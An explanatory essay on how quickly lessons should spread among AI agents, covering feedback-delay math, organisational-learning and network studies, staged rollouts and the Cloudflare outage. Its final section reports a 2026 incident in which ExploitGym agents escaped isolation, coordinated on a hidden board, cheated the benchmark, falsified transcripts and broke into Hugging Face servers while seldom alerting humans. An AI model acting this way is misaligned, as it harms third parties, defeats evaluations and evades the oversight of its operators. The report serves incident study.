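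Neither of these studies tested whether a diagnosis helps with new tasks, and the results that bear on that question are modest. ReasoningBank gained only a little from failures, and in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, even verified lessons mostly didn't carry over because they were tied too closely to the original tasks. A review designed to find one step may produce lessons that are just as narrow. Qi and colleagues conclude from their survey that most multi-agent systems have no way to use a diagnosis to change their structure, for example by dividing roles differently. In the refund example, the useful change might be to add a second checker, which can't be done by storing a lesson in memory.

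A better test would compare the review's lessons with placebos. For each failure, the shop could write one lesson about the step the review blamed and another about a step chosen at random. It could then run copies of its agents on a few hundred old refund requests, some with the first lesson and some with the second. If both groups made the same number of wrong refunds, the review would have added nothing beyond a general reminder to be careful.

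## How fast should a lesson spread?

After a lesson passes a post-mortem, the operator decides how quickly it reaches the agents. If the lesson is false, a quick release lets it affect more customers before anyone finds out. Spreading a true lesson quickly can also do harm, because agents may all react to the same evidence at once, or settle on a decent method before any of them has found a better one.

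### Ten agents making the same correction

Suppose the shop's shared memory holds a limit on the refunds that agents can pay without asking a supervisor. The limit is £500 but should be £600. Each of the ten agents works out from recent complaints that it is £100 too low and cautiously raises it by only 30% of the gap, or £30, before seeing what the others have done. Together they raise it by £300, three times the gap, to £800, which is £200 too high. In the next round each agent takes off 30% of the new gap, or £60, and the limit falls to £200, which is £400 too low. The error doubles and changes sign every round, even though each agent tries to correct only 30% of it.

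Let $e_t$ be the gap in round $t$, and let $k$ be the share of it that all the corrections remove together. If everyone works from the current gap, then

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - k e_t = (1-k)\,e_t.$$

The gap shrinks only if $1-k$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, so $k$ must be between 0 and 2. A single agent can correct 150% of the gap and still close it, with errors of £100, −£50, £25 and so on. At 200%, it swings between £100 too low and £100 too high forever. The ten agents had $k = 3$, which is outside this range.

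Old information lowers the limit. If the agents see the gap as it was one round earlier, then

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - k e_{t-1}.$$

Trying a solution of the form $e_t = z^t$ gives $z^2 - z + k = 0$, so

$$z = \frac{1 \pm \sqrt{1-4k}}{2}.$$

For $k$ up to ¼, both values of $z$ lie between 0 and 1, and the gap shrinks smoothly. Above ¼, they are complex numbers, so the gap swings back and forth. The two values are then equal in size and their product is $k$, so each has size $\sqrt{k}$, and the swings die out only if $k$ is below 1. If a single agent corrects the whole gap every day using yesterday's figure ($k = 1$), the gaps will be 100, 100, 0, −100, −100, 0, and the cycle then repeats forever.

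For feedback that is $d$ rounds old, the limit on the agents' combined correction per round is $2\sin\bigl(\pi/(4d+2)\bigr)$ of the gap. At six rounds the limit is about 0.24, so ten agents correcting equally would each have to correct less than 2.4% of the gap per round.

The trouble arises only when agents correct one shared quantity. If each agent had its own refund limit and moved it 30% of the way, the average would also move 30% of the way. Most lessons about how to do a job are similar, because each agent adjusts only its own behavior. The trouble does arise with shared budgets, stock orders and common instructions. For example, ten agents can each add "be less strict" to the same page of instructions.

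One remedy is to put a single agent in charge of each shared setting. Another is to reject an edit if the setting has changed since the agent read it, which database engineers call optimistic concurrency control. The first agent would raise the limit to £530, and the others would have to reread it before editing. After ten such edits, $0.7^{10}$ or about 3% of the gap would remain, and the limit would be roughly £597.

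### Agents that adapt to one another

Agents can also learn about each other, and such lessons go out of date when the other agent learns something too. Suppose one agent prepares refunds and another checks them. The preparer notices that the checker catches nearly every mistake, and concludes that it can work faster. In the same week, the checker notices that the preparer hardly ever makes a mistake, and concludes that it can check only one refund in ten. Both lessons were true when the agents wrote them, but they stop being true once both agents act on them. Letting one agent change at a time would have helped, because the checker would then have based its lesson on the preparer's new habits.

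If the two have opposing interests, they may never settle on fixed strategies. Take a fraudster who can use either of two payment channels and an agent that can watch only one of them closely. The fraudster leaves whichever channel the agent is watching closely, and the agent then follows. Bowling and Veloso (2001), in *Convergence of Gradient Dynamics with a Variable Learning Rate*, start from an earlier proof about repeated games of this kind. If each player keeps shifting towards whatever would have earned a higher payoff, average payoffs settle over time, but the strategies may cycle forever.

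Their remedy is a rule called "Win or Learn Fast". Let $p$ be the probability that a player chooses the first of two actions, and let $g$ be the rate at which its expected payoff would rise if $p$ rose. The player updates

$$p \leftarrow p + \eta\,\ell\,g,$$

where $\eta$ is a small fixed step and $\ell$ is a multiplier, small when the player is winning and large when it is losing. A player is winning if its current strategy earns more against the current opponent than its equilibrium strategy would. Since players seldom know the equilibrium, the practical version compares the current strategy with the player's own average strategy so far.

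A winning player is profiting from a mistake that its opponent will soon correct, so it has little reason to commit further to its current strategy. A losing player should change its strategy quickly. With this change, the players' strategies spiral in toward the equilibrium instead of circling it. *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate* (Bowling and Veloso, 2002) proves this only for a restricted class of simple repeated games, but the method also did well in experiments on more general games.

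Agents that learn through written notes have no multiplier to adjust, but the operator can still imitate the rule by releasing changes quickly when results are bad and slowly when they are good. On Monday the shop wasn't losing money by being too strict, so the operator would have delayed the refund note but sent out a warning about a new fraud at once. The rule works only if the operator has a reliable measure of how well the shop is doing. By Tuesday evening the customer ratings looked excellent, and an operator who relied on them would have been slow to withdraw the note.

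### Why slow learners can help the group

The refund-limit example had a known right answer. When nobody knows the best method yet, quick learning has another drawback, which March (1991) showed in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* by simulating an organisation of 50 people. Reality in the simulation consists of 30 statements, each true or false. For each statement, every member starts with a randomly assigned right belief, wrong belief or no opinion. The organisation also has a "code", a set of official beliefs that starts out blank and works much like a shared memory.

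In each round, wherever the code has a view and a member's belief differs from it, the member adopts the code's belief with probability $p_1$. The code in turn learns from those members whose beliefs are more accurate than its own. If $k$ more of them disagree with the code on some fact than agree with it, the code switches to their view with probability

$$1-(1-p_2)^k.$$

With $p_2 = 0.5$ and three more members against than for, for example, it switches 87.5% of the time.

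The members and the code always end up agreeing, though they can agree on something false. Final knowledge was by far the highest when the code learned quickly from members who learned slowly from it. The code is usually more accurate than the average member, so a member gains by adopting its beliefs at once. But the code can improve only by learning from members who disagree with it, and members who quickly adopt its beliefs stop disagreeing before it has learned what they knew.

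March also mixed fast learners ($p_1 = 0.9$) with slow ones ($p_1 = 0.1$). These mixed groups ended up knowing more than groups in which everyone learned at the mixed groups' average rate. The slow learners contributed most of the improvement, but the fast learners got most of the early benefit, so March doubted that enough people would choose to learn slowly. An operator of AI agents can avoid this problem by keeping some of them off the shared memory for a while.

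The case for having some members learn slowly is stronger when the facts change. When each fact had a 2% chance of flipping each round, the code's accuracy rose for a time and then fell to the level of chance, because everyone had come to agree and nobody was left to contradict a belief that had become false. Replacing about a tenth of the members with newcomers each round prevented this, even though the newcomers knew less on average than the members they replaced. *Cautious Exploitation*, a later study of how organisations search, reports that updating beliefs slowly while mostly using the best-known option worked well in a wide variety of settings.

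Two differences call for caution in applying this to language models. March's newcomers held random beliefs, whereas a fresh copy of the same model has the same blind spots as the old one, so there is no variety of views for slower learning to preserve. The simulation can also compute which members are more accurate than the code, while the shop would have to work that out from its own records.

### Should everyone see every result?

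An operator can also slow learning by limiting who sees whose results. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) gives an example with four medical researchers, who put the chance that a new treatment beats the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%, so only the last two try it. The new treatment is better, but both researchers who try it get disappointing results. Each such result has a 40% chance of occurring if the treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse, so it multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by two-thirds.

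If everyone sees both results, the most optimistic researcher's confidence in the new treatment drops from 66% to 46%. All four researchers go back to the old treatment, so they get no more evidence about the new one and never discover their mistake. If she had seen only her own result, her confidence would have dropped to about 56% and she would have tried the new treatment again. The chance of two such results in a row is $0.4^2 = 16\%$, so this outcome is not rare.

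Zollman then simulated larger groups of researchers, with 10,000 runs for each arrangement. Groups in which everyone saw everyone else's results settled fastest but were the most likely to give up on the better treatment. Groups arranged in a circle, where each researcher saw only two neighbours' results, were the slowest and most reliable. In groups of six, about four times as many researchers changed treatment after a disappointing round when links were dense as when they were sparse. In a sparse group, fewer researchers see a run of bad luck, but fewer also see good results.

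Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model with many other settings and found that sparse links helped mostly on hard problems, such as Zollman's, where the new treatment worked 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%. An average over 100 patients is typically off by about five percentage points, so a difference of a tenth of a point is almost impossible to detect. With a larger difference, bigger groups or more data per researcher, sparse links only slowed everyone down. Collecting more data before deciding can also prevent the error, without keeping anyone uninformed.

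Monday's note is also a different kind of mistake from the one in Zollman's model. The researchers in that model drop a good idea too soon and stop collecting evidence about it, whereas the shop adopted a bad idea, collected plenty of evidence about it, and misread that evidence.

### Experiments that disagree

In 2007, David Lazer and Allan Friedman reached a conclusion like Zollman's using a different kind of problem. Their simulated agents looked for the best combination of many settings, where the value of one setting depends on the others. Each agent copied a neighbour that was doing better. If none was, it tried changing one setting in its own solution. An agent searching this way can reach a solution that no single change improves, even though a much better one exists. Fully connected groups did better at first, but groups with only local links did better in the long run because their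 agents didn't all copy the same early success.

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts then tested the idea on people and got the opposite result. *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012) reports 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people, connected by different communication networks, looked for good solutions to a complex problem. Networks that spread information quickly did better, even though the problem had features that theorists had expected to favour slow ones. Mason and Watts explain this by the players' freedom to decide when to copy and when to explore, and by the network's partial influence on those decisions.

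The question is still unsettled. In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) ran 16 competitions among groups of data scientists building statistical models. The groups with inefficient networks consistently found better solutions. Participants adopted a new solution only if it was better than their own, a rule much like Lazer and Friedman's.

The copying rule may explain much of the disagreement. Daniel Barkoczi and Mirta Galesic obtained both results from one simulation in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (2016). Dense networks did better when members copied the solution most of their contacts used, and sparse ones did better when members copied their most successful contact. A majority takes time to form, which gives members time to explore, whereas in a dense network everyone can copy the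 same leader in a single round.

The best network density also depends on what agents do besides copying. In *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), simulated agents could either copy a solution or work with a neighbour to find one that neither would have found alone. Sparse networks did best when agents mostly copied, and dense ones when they mostly collaborated. The best strategy was to do one and then the other. When a fully connected group collaborated for at least one round first, a single round of copying brought everyone to the best member's level. Because copying is so fast in a dense network, there is little reason to start it early.

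The kind of task also matters. *Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) gave groups of 16 people a complex problem that required gathering and interpreting information. Groups with dense clusters of contacts gathered more varied information but came up with less varied theories. *Multidisciplinary learning through collective performance favors decentralization* (Meluso and Hébert-Dufresne, 2023) similarly found that teams with more interaction were better at refining their work, while teams with less were better at innovating, though the effects were modest.

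Fast sharing therefore suits tasks where agents are collecting facts or refining a method that already works, and where results are clear enough that agents won't abandon a good idea after a little bad luck. It is riskier where the best approach is still unknown, several parts of the solution depend on one another, and everyone copies whoever is ahead. In the economic model in *Experimentation in Networks* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2024), people experiment less when they can learn from others' successes. They do best with a moderate number of links, enough to spread discoveries while leaving some reason to make them.

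### What language-model agents add

The closest tests with language-model agents varied how much the agents shared, but not how quickly a finding reached the others. The 2026 ScaleMAS experiments fit the result on facts and theories only loosely at best. A shared store helped more on web research, which is mostly about finding facts, than on mathematical proofs, which depend more on finding the right idea. But it helped least on finding contradictions in documents, which is also about finding facts.

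Individually edited lessons did better in FederatedSkill, which gives some support for keeping agents different. However, this may be because the lessons suited the models that used them, not because the agents kept exploring different methods.

None of this shows whether a fleet of agents would find better methods if lessons spread more slowly. An operator could test that cheaply by running two fleets on the same old tasks, one sharing lessons after every task and the other once a week. If the weekly fleet did worse at first but better by the end, March's effect would apply to language models too. If both fleets ran on a single model, they might show little difference, because the agents would largely agree before sharing anything.

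### Releasing a lesson before its results are in

Most practical decisions about speed involve a simpler risk. A fleet may use a bad lesson thousands of times before the first consequences appear.

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 agents that each complete ten tasks an hour, and the outcome of each task is known six hours after it is completed. If the operator gives all the agents a new lesson immediately, they will complete $1{,}000 \times 10 \times 6 = 60{,}000$ tasks with it before the first outcome is known. If the operator tries the lesson on 5% of the agents first, they will complete 3,000.

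Waiting has a price if the lesson is good. Say that a good lesson raises the success rate by 2 percentage points and a bad one lowers it by 20, and that the operator believes with probability $c$ that this one is good. The trial agents use it under either plan, so only the other 57,000 tasks matter. Releasing the lesson to the agents that do those tasks changes their success rate by an average of

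$$2c - 20(1-c) = 22c - 20$$

percentage points. That is positive only if $c$ exceeds $20/22$, or about 91%. At 80% confidence, immediate release would cost about 1,370 successful tasks on average. At 95% confidence, holding the trial would cost about 510.

Few post-mortems justify 91% confidence, because automated reviews so often misidentify the step that caused the failure. An operator can't assume that a lesson about the wrong step is harmless, though it may be.

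When the stakes are reversed, the same calculation favours speed. Suppose a warning about a new fraud gains 20 points if it is right and loses 2 if it is wrong, because agents hold up some legitimate payments. Immediate release is then worthwhile once confidence exceeds $2/22$, or about 9%. In general, the threshold is the loss from a bad lesson divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from a good one. A shop can therefore sensibly hold back a refund lesson it is fairly sure of, yet send out a fraud warning it is only half sure is right.

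### Why gradual release isn't enough

The trial helps because the operator waits for results. If a share $s$ of $N$ agents take part, each completes $r$ tasks an hour, and outcomes take $D$ hours, the trial protects

$$(1-s)\,N r D$$

tasks from a possible bad lesson. With instant outcomes, $D$ is zero and the trial protects nothing, since the operator could release the lesson to everyone and withdraw it at the first sign of trouble. With outcomes after one minute, a full release would expose only about 170 tasks.

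A gradual release can still spread a lesson too fast if it expands before outcomes are known. Suppose the first outcomes arrive after six hours. The operator starts with 5% of agents, moves to 25% after one hour, and includes everyone after two. The agents complete 500 tasks with the lesson in the first hour, 2,500 in the second and 40,000 in the next four. That makes 43,000 tasks before anyone knows an outcome, compared with 3,000 if the operator had stayed at 5%.

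The right size for the trial depends on what the operator wants to detect. With a success rate of around 80%, chance moves the average over 3,000 tasks by about 0.7 percentage points, so a 20-point loss will be unmistakable and a 2-point gain will probably show. With ten agents and 600 tasks, chance moves the average by about 1.6 points. The operator would still see the 20-point loss but couldn't confirm the 2-point gain. Rare harms are harder to catch at either size. If a lesson causes a serious error once in 10,000 tasks, a trial of 3,000 tasks has only a 26% chance of including at least one.

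In a trial of this kind, the trial agents must write their notes to a separate part of the memory, or the other agents will pick up the lesson from those notes. The operator must also judge the results by the shop's policy, not by customer ratings.

### The Cloudflare outage

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between many websites and their visitors. Its software tells people from bots with a machine-learning model, and reads a "feature file" that lists the traits the model uses. In the company's outage of 18 November 2025, an automated system sent one bad update to every machine, though no language-model agents were involved.

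According to Cloudflare's post-mortem (2025), a change to database permissions made a query return duplicate entries, which doubled the size of the feature file. The system then distributed the file across the whole network. The file exceeded the size limit of the software that read it, and the software crashed. Visitors began seeing errors at 11:20 UTC. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on monitoring from outside, reports that a significant share of the services it tracked were returning errors within minutes.

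The engineers first suspected a large attack. After they found the file, they stopped distributing it and restored an earlier version. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and everything was working normally by 17:06.

The consequences here were almost immediate, but the outage lasted for hours because the engineers also had to find the cause and undo it. The delay $D$ in the calculation should therefore run from a lesson's release to its withdrawal. A trial can also shorten this delay. If only a few machines had received the new file and only those had crashed, the engineers would have had a strong reason to check the file first.

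Cloudflare was introducing the database change gradually. The system built a new feature file every few minutes, and the file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had answered the query. The network therefore kept failing and recovering, which made an attack seem more likely. The company had staged the change to the database but not the release of the file that the database produced. A shop could make the same mistake by testing a new model on one agent while letting that agent write lessons for all ten.

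Cloudflare had good reason to distribute the file quickly, because bots change their tactics and the defence has to keep up. Testing each file for a full day would have made it less useful. But a size check, or a rule that a machine keeps its old file if the new one fails to load, takes only seconds. Cloudflare said afterwards that it would treat its own configuration files as warily as files from users and add more switches for turning features off across the network.

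### What should set the speed

The right speed depends mainly on how much harm a mistake does, whether anyone can reverse it, and how long the mistake takes to show up. The four lessons below could all come from the refund shop in the same week.

| Lesson | If it is wrong | When the mistake shows | Sensible release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold payments that match a new fraud pattern for an hour | Some honest customers wait | Within hours | Everyone now, with an expiry date |
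| Send refunds through a different payment address | The payment fails and the agent tries again | In seconds | One attempt, then everyone |
| Apologise before explaining a delay | Very little | After many conversations | Half the agents, for a long time |
| Grant refunds after thirty days | The money is gone | When finance reviews the week | One agent, until the review |

The apology goes to half the agents because its effect is probably small, and comparing two large groups gives the best chance of measuring it. The payment address doesn't need a long trial if a wrong address would make the payment fail. If a wrong address could send the money to a stranger, the lesson would need the same treatment as the refund rule.

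An expiry date makes it safer to release a lesson quickly. The fraud warning could lapse after two days unless someone confirms it, so a false alarm would end without anyone having to find and delete it. To avoid overshoot, agents should change a shared limit at most once a week if the shop gets its figures weekly, because any extra change would respond to a gap that an earlier change may already have closed.

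Varied tasks are a reason to spread a lesson more slowly and to measure its trial in relevant cases instead of hours. If 1% of requests concern late refunds, a trial of 3,000 tasks contains about thirty of them. Chance alone can easily move the success rate on thirty cases by seven percentage points, so the shop could detect a disaster but couldn't tell a slightly good rule from a slightly bad one. If late parcels caused only three of those thirty requests, the shop would learn almost nothing about the exception that the supervisor approved on Monday.

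## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart shared lessons with one another for five days. The company had launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own closed environment, to measure how well its models could break into software. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

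Two reports on the incident appeared on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did and why. Two of the three investigators work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The other report, a technical report from OpenAI, also covers the months before the attack.

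### A test that many agents couldn't pass

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, the agent must use a given flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Some tasks are unintentionally impossible because the given flaw doesn't lead to the flag. According to OpenAI, no model had solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore nearly fifty times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved.

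Many agents had budgets that let them run for days, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. Agents stuck on an impossible task looked for other ways to pass. Some noticed traces of other agents in a software store they all used, and late on 8 July one of them left a message there asking for ideas.

| Time since the first message | Agents posting | Messages |
|---|---|---|
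| 3 hours | 53 | 1,188 |
| 6 hours | 76 | 1,953 |
| About five days | about 1,200 | over 70,000, including files |

Some of the later growth came from new arrivals, because OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July.

Within an hour of the first message, an agent suggested a way to work out any task's flag without solving the task. Another agent later confirmed that the result matched a real flag. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would study their records and disqualify any flag they hadn't earned. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the unearned flags and received full marks. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive the scorer they expected, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work.

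The false belief lasted because no agent could look at the scorer. When the agent that had started the board handed its notes to a newcomer, it presented the scorer's strictness as an established fact. Other mistakes didn't last as long. When some agents' environments restarted unexpectedly, others blamed a shortage of memory, but they dropped that explanation after several agents reported restarts with no shortage. This fits the earlier suggestion that errors shrink when agents have their own evidence to check them against. It isn't a clean test, though, because any agent could also have picked up the belief about the scorer from the paper rather than the board.

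### How the agents worked together

The board was a shared memory that nobody had designed. Linking every pair of 1,200 agents directly would take about 720,000 links, but each agent needed only one link to the board. Most early messages were requests for help. Over the whole period, Wijk and colleagues counted about 37,000 messages that shared information or ideas, 19,000 questions and requests, 6,700 results and 3,800 messages that coordinated work. The agents also exchanged more than 5,000 files, many of them tools.

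About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder gave it a file of findings, which saved it from repeating some source code inspection. The new agent complained in its reasoning of "too many duplicate efforts" and began assigning work to others. While it was active, it sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work traceable to it. Although every agent could read everything on the board, in practice the board had some of the features of a star network, in which one central member connects to the others.

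Agents also developed rules for shared tools and files. They used HOLD to ask others to wait and VETO to block a proposal, and a file's "owner" had the final say over it. In one case, a team's shared file disappeared and its owner didn't respond. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write to the file. It checked what the team had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. The owner thanked it when it returned.

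The rules often worked less well. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto on a risky proposal, then went ahead when nobody answered. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 did this, which gave the board a basic way to trace messages to their authors. But at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

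Useful inventions didn't always spread quickly. An agent created the first known personal mailbox on the evening of 9 July, and nobody used it. Another agent had the same idea about five hours later, and the first clear case of copying came about eight hours after that. A mailbox is useful only once others write to it, which may explain the delay. The form of a lesson probably mattered too. At least three agents seem to have found ways to falsify parts of their own records before a similar method, which came with ready-made code and instructions, caught on.

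### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some experiments could end an agent's run, so only an agent willing to fail its own task could carry them out. In one case, an agent near the end of its budget agreed to try to force a restart, announced the attempt and then went silent. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to try the same thing. The whole group had learned from one failure, as supporters of pooling would hope, but this failure was unusually easy to interpret because the agent had announced what it was about to do.

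Agents near the end of their budgets often volunteered for these experiments, and the coordinator appointed recruiters to find more. Recruiters could be pushy. One reluctant agent went along partly because it had promised to, and other agents persuaded one with a very large remaining budget to end its run early. However, the agent that invented one of the experiments, a way of reporting on the scorer after a run had ended, removed its own version minutes before submitting. It judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit to others.

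Some of the group's sacrifices were based on bad advice. After two waves of restarts, an agent used the interval between them to predict a third and persuaded others to hurry their experiments. The next wave came much later than the agent had predicted.

Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. They base this on their reading of the records, since there was no comparison group without a board. Some experiments clearly needed a second agent to receive the results. But by 13 July the agents still hadn't found a general way to deceive the scorer they imagined, and the investigators couldn't tell how much of the coordination had helped the agents rather than distracted them.

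### How hundreds of agents joined the attack

Agents hoped that Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scorer worked. Early on 11 July, one of them found a way to extract data from the company's servers. Another agent reproduced the finding and posted its version on the board. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to join in, and the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. By the afternoon, the attack accounted for about 60% of the board's traffic.

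Of the 533 agents active on the board in this period, over 90% joined, though some may have taken part only briefly. In the epidemic-style model of spread, that would suggest a very high chance of transmission. But the agents may have joined so readily because they shared inclinations, since about 95% of those in the attack ran on the same internal research model and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The board still seems to have affected the timing, because these agents had been reading it for at least four hours before the attack began and changed course only after the finding appeared.

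Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work, or the work had been divided up | 25 |
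| Restart the program under attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail. If the table is roughly right, few agents joined because they were directly assigned to, and most needed only to hear about an opportunity.

The two reports differ on the main motive. OpenAI describes an attempt to steal solutions, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that most agents wanted to understand the scorer. The difference affects the remedy, because telling the agents how the scorer worked might have removed an interest in it, while hiding the answers better wouldn't have.

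Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". Another decided that the activity was malicious and declined to take part. A third avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using its access. Another asked on the board for permission to email a researcher for data, and obeyed when another agent vetoed the email as manipulative. Agents could therefore restrain one another through the board, but hardly any of them opposed the much more serious violation already under way.

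The investigators searched all the transcripts and found only three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human. None of those agents alerted one. Some instead raised their concerns on the board, where most of the readers were taking part in the incident.

Many agents had stopped by early on 12 July, including all eleven of the attack's main coordinators. They mostly stopped at the same moment, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. By then, according to OpenAI, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories.

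### The repair that came too early

OpenAI had investigated these agents' predecessors a week before the attack. Agents in training had been leaving each other notes in the same software store since May, when one asked for a file that its task required. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, where they saw agents using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Heavy use by agents brought the store down on 4 July, and responders then found that agents had taken control of it.

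OpenAI repaired the weakness it had found and replaced the store, which erased the messages. It resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day agents had started a new board. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, and says that the leaders responsible for incidents hadn't understood the importance of the agents' communication. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

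Erasing the board removed the agents' messages, but the agents still tended to look for one another. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data that the agents were supposed to keep separate, had risen sharply. OpenAI believes that training had reinforced the behaviour. If so, part of what the agents had learned was in the model's weights, and replacing a shared store couldn't remove it.

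The early-July review found and fixed a real technical cause, but agents still faced impossible tasks and were still inclined to cooperate on cheating. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it tested this on a case whose outcome it already knew.

### Three visits and 1,300 transcripts

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits. They started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and soon had about 285. A check by OpenAI later suggested that these covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, they received a much fuller set, bringing the total to about 1,300.

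The missing records had caused misunderstandings. The investigators had taken the coordinator's name, which began with "PHASEONE", for a stage in a project, and realised only on the third visit that it was an agent. To test the fuller set of records, they picked 100 messages at random and traced 99 to an agent whose transcript they had. They estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

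Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than the logs on which automated attribution had struggled. The investigators therefore relied heavily on agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One of these agents missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One, for example, described a deceptive change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious.

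GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, so the analysts could share blind spots with the agents they were studying. Wijk and colleagues did not notice any analyst lying but doubt they would have caught it. They spot-checked the analysts' work and read many messages themselves, which makes the main sequence of events more reliable than the finer classifications.

The transcripts weren't entirely reliable either. Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of them, or about 7%. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer, not people. An earlier search for deception had missed these entries, and the later search might have missed subtler changes.

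### How independent was the investigation?

OpenAI decided which dates the investigators could cover, and could remove any non-public information from their report. It limited them to thirty excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although the private version of the report had more than a hundred. The agreement excluded several important questions, including how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's planned repairs would work. The investigators also couldn't question the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident and said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

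Critics objected that a report can't count as independent if the company it covers can redact it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also pointed out that OpenAI hadn't published the exact prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI instructed the agents to use only the intended flaw, which partly answers that criticism, but outsiders still can't judge the wording.

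The investigators disclose a conflict of interest. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledge that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but stand by their conclusions. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. They also say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

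Before the investigation, METR had called on companies to log serious incidents and to have independent researchers lead or closely review inquiries into the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access METR considers necessary. The inquiry at OpenAI provided about half of that access.

| Access METR called for | What the investigators had |
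|---|---|
| Running every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts or working test environments | Nearly complete transcripts for the main period |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, since training was out of scope |

Without access to the main model, the investigators couldn't rerun an agent with the board removed to see whether it still attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had good reason to secure a model that had just broken into another company, but a supervised test in a closed environment would have provided evidence about the cause that transcripts can't. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so a quick, narrow report like this one could come first without replacing it.

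### What each position can claim

Supporters of pooling can cite how quickly the agents learned. Agents with different tasks and no prior contact built common tools, learned from one another's failures and handed work on when their budgets ran out. The case also shows that pooling helps agents pursue whatever goal they have, including one their operator would have forbidden. ShareMem and similar systems measure success by whether agents complete their tasks, so a shared way of cheating could be rated as an excellent lesson.

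For those who favour independence, the attack shows what can happen when a barrier between similar agents fails. One agent's discovery reached hundreds of others within hours, and the agents had few differences that might have led them to object. But OpenAI had already tried to keep these agents apart, and they still met through a service they all needed. Even if isolation had worked, each agent could have looked for its own way to cheat.

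One reliable answer could have corrected the false belief about the scorer, which gives some support to the case for checked sharing. But the agents did check a good deal. They tested the method for producing flags against a real flag, and reproduced the Hugging Face finding before most of them acted on it. Both findings were correct. However, the agents almost never checked whether they were allowed to use a method, only whether it worked. A store that admits only verified lessons would also need someone outside the group to check whether the methods are allowed.

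None of this shows how often other agents would behave this way. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier produced by impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. In its later tests, adding the software and instructions from its products could cut attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot. Both could be right, since a rare combination of conditions can still reveal what agents can do together.

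The 90% figure doesn't show how many agents with solvable tasks and ordinary safeguards would have joined after reading the same messages. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but only about 1,200 used the board, and most of those had impossible tasks. The 533 agents behind the figure had also already spent hours among other agents that were looking for ways to cheat.
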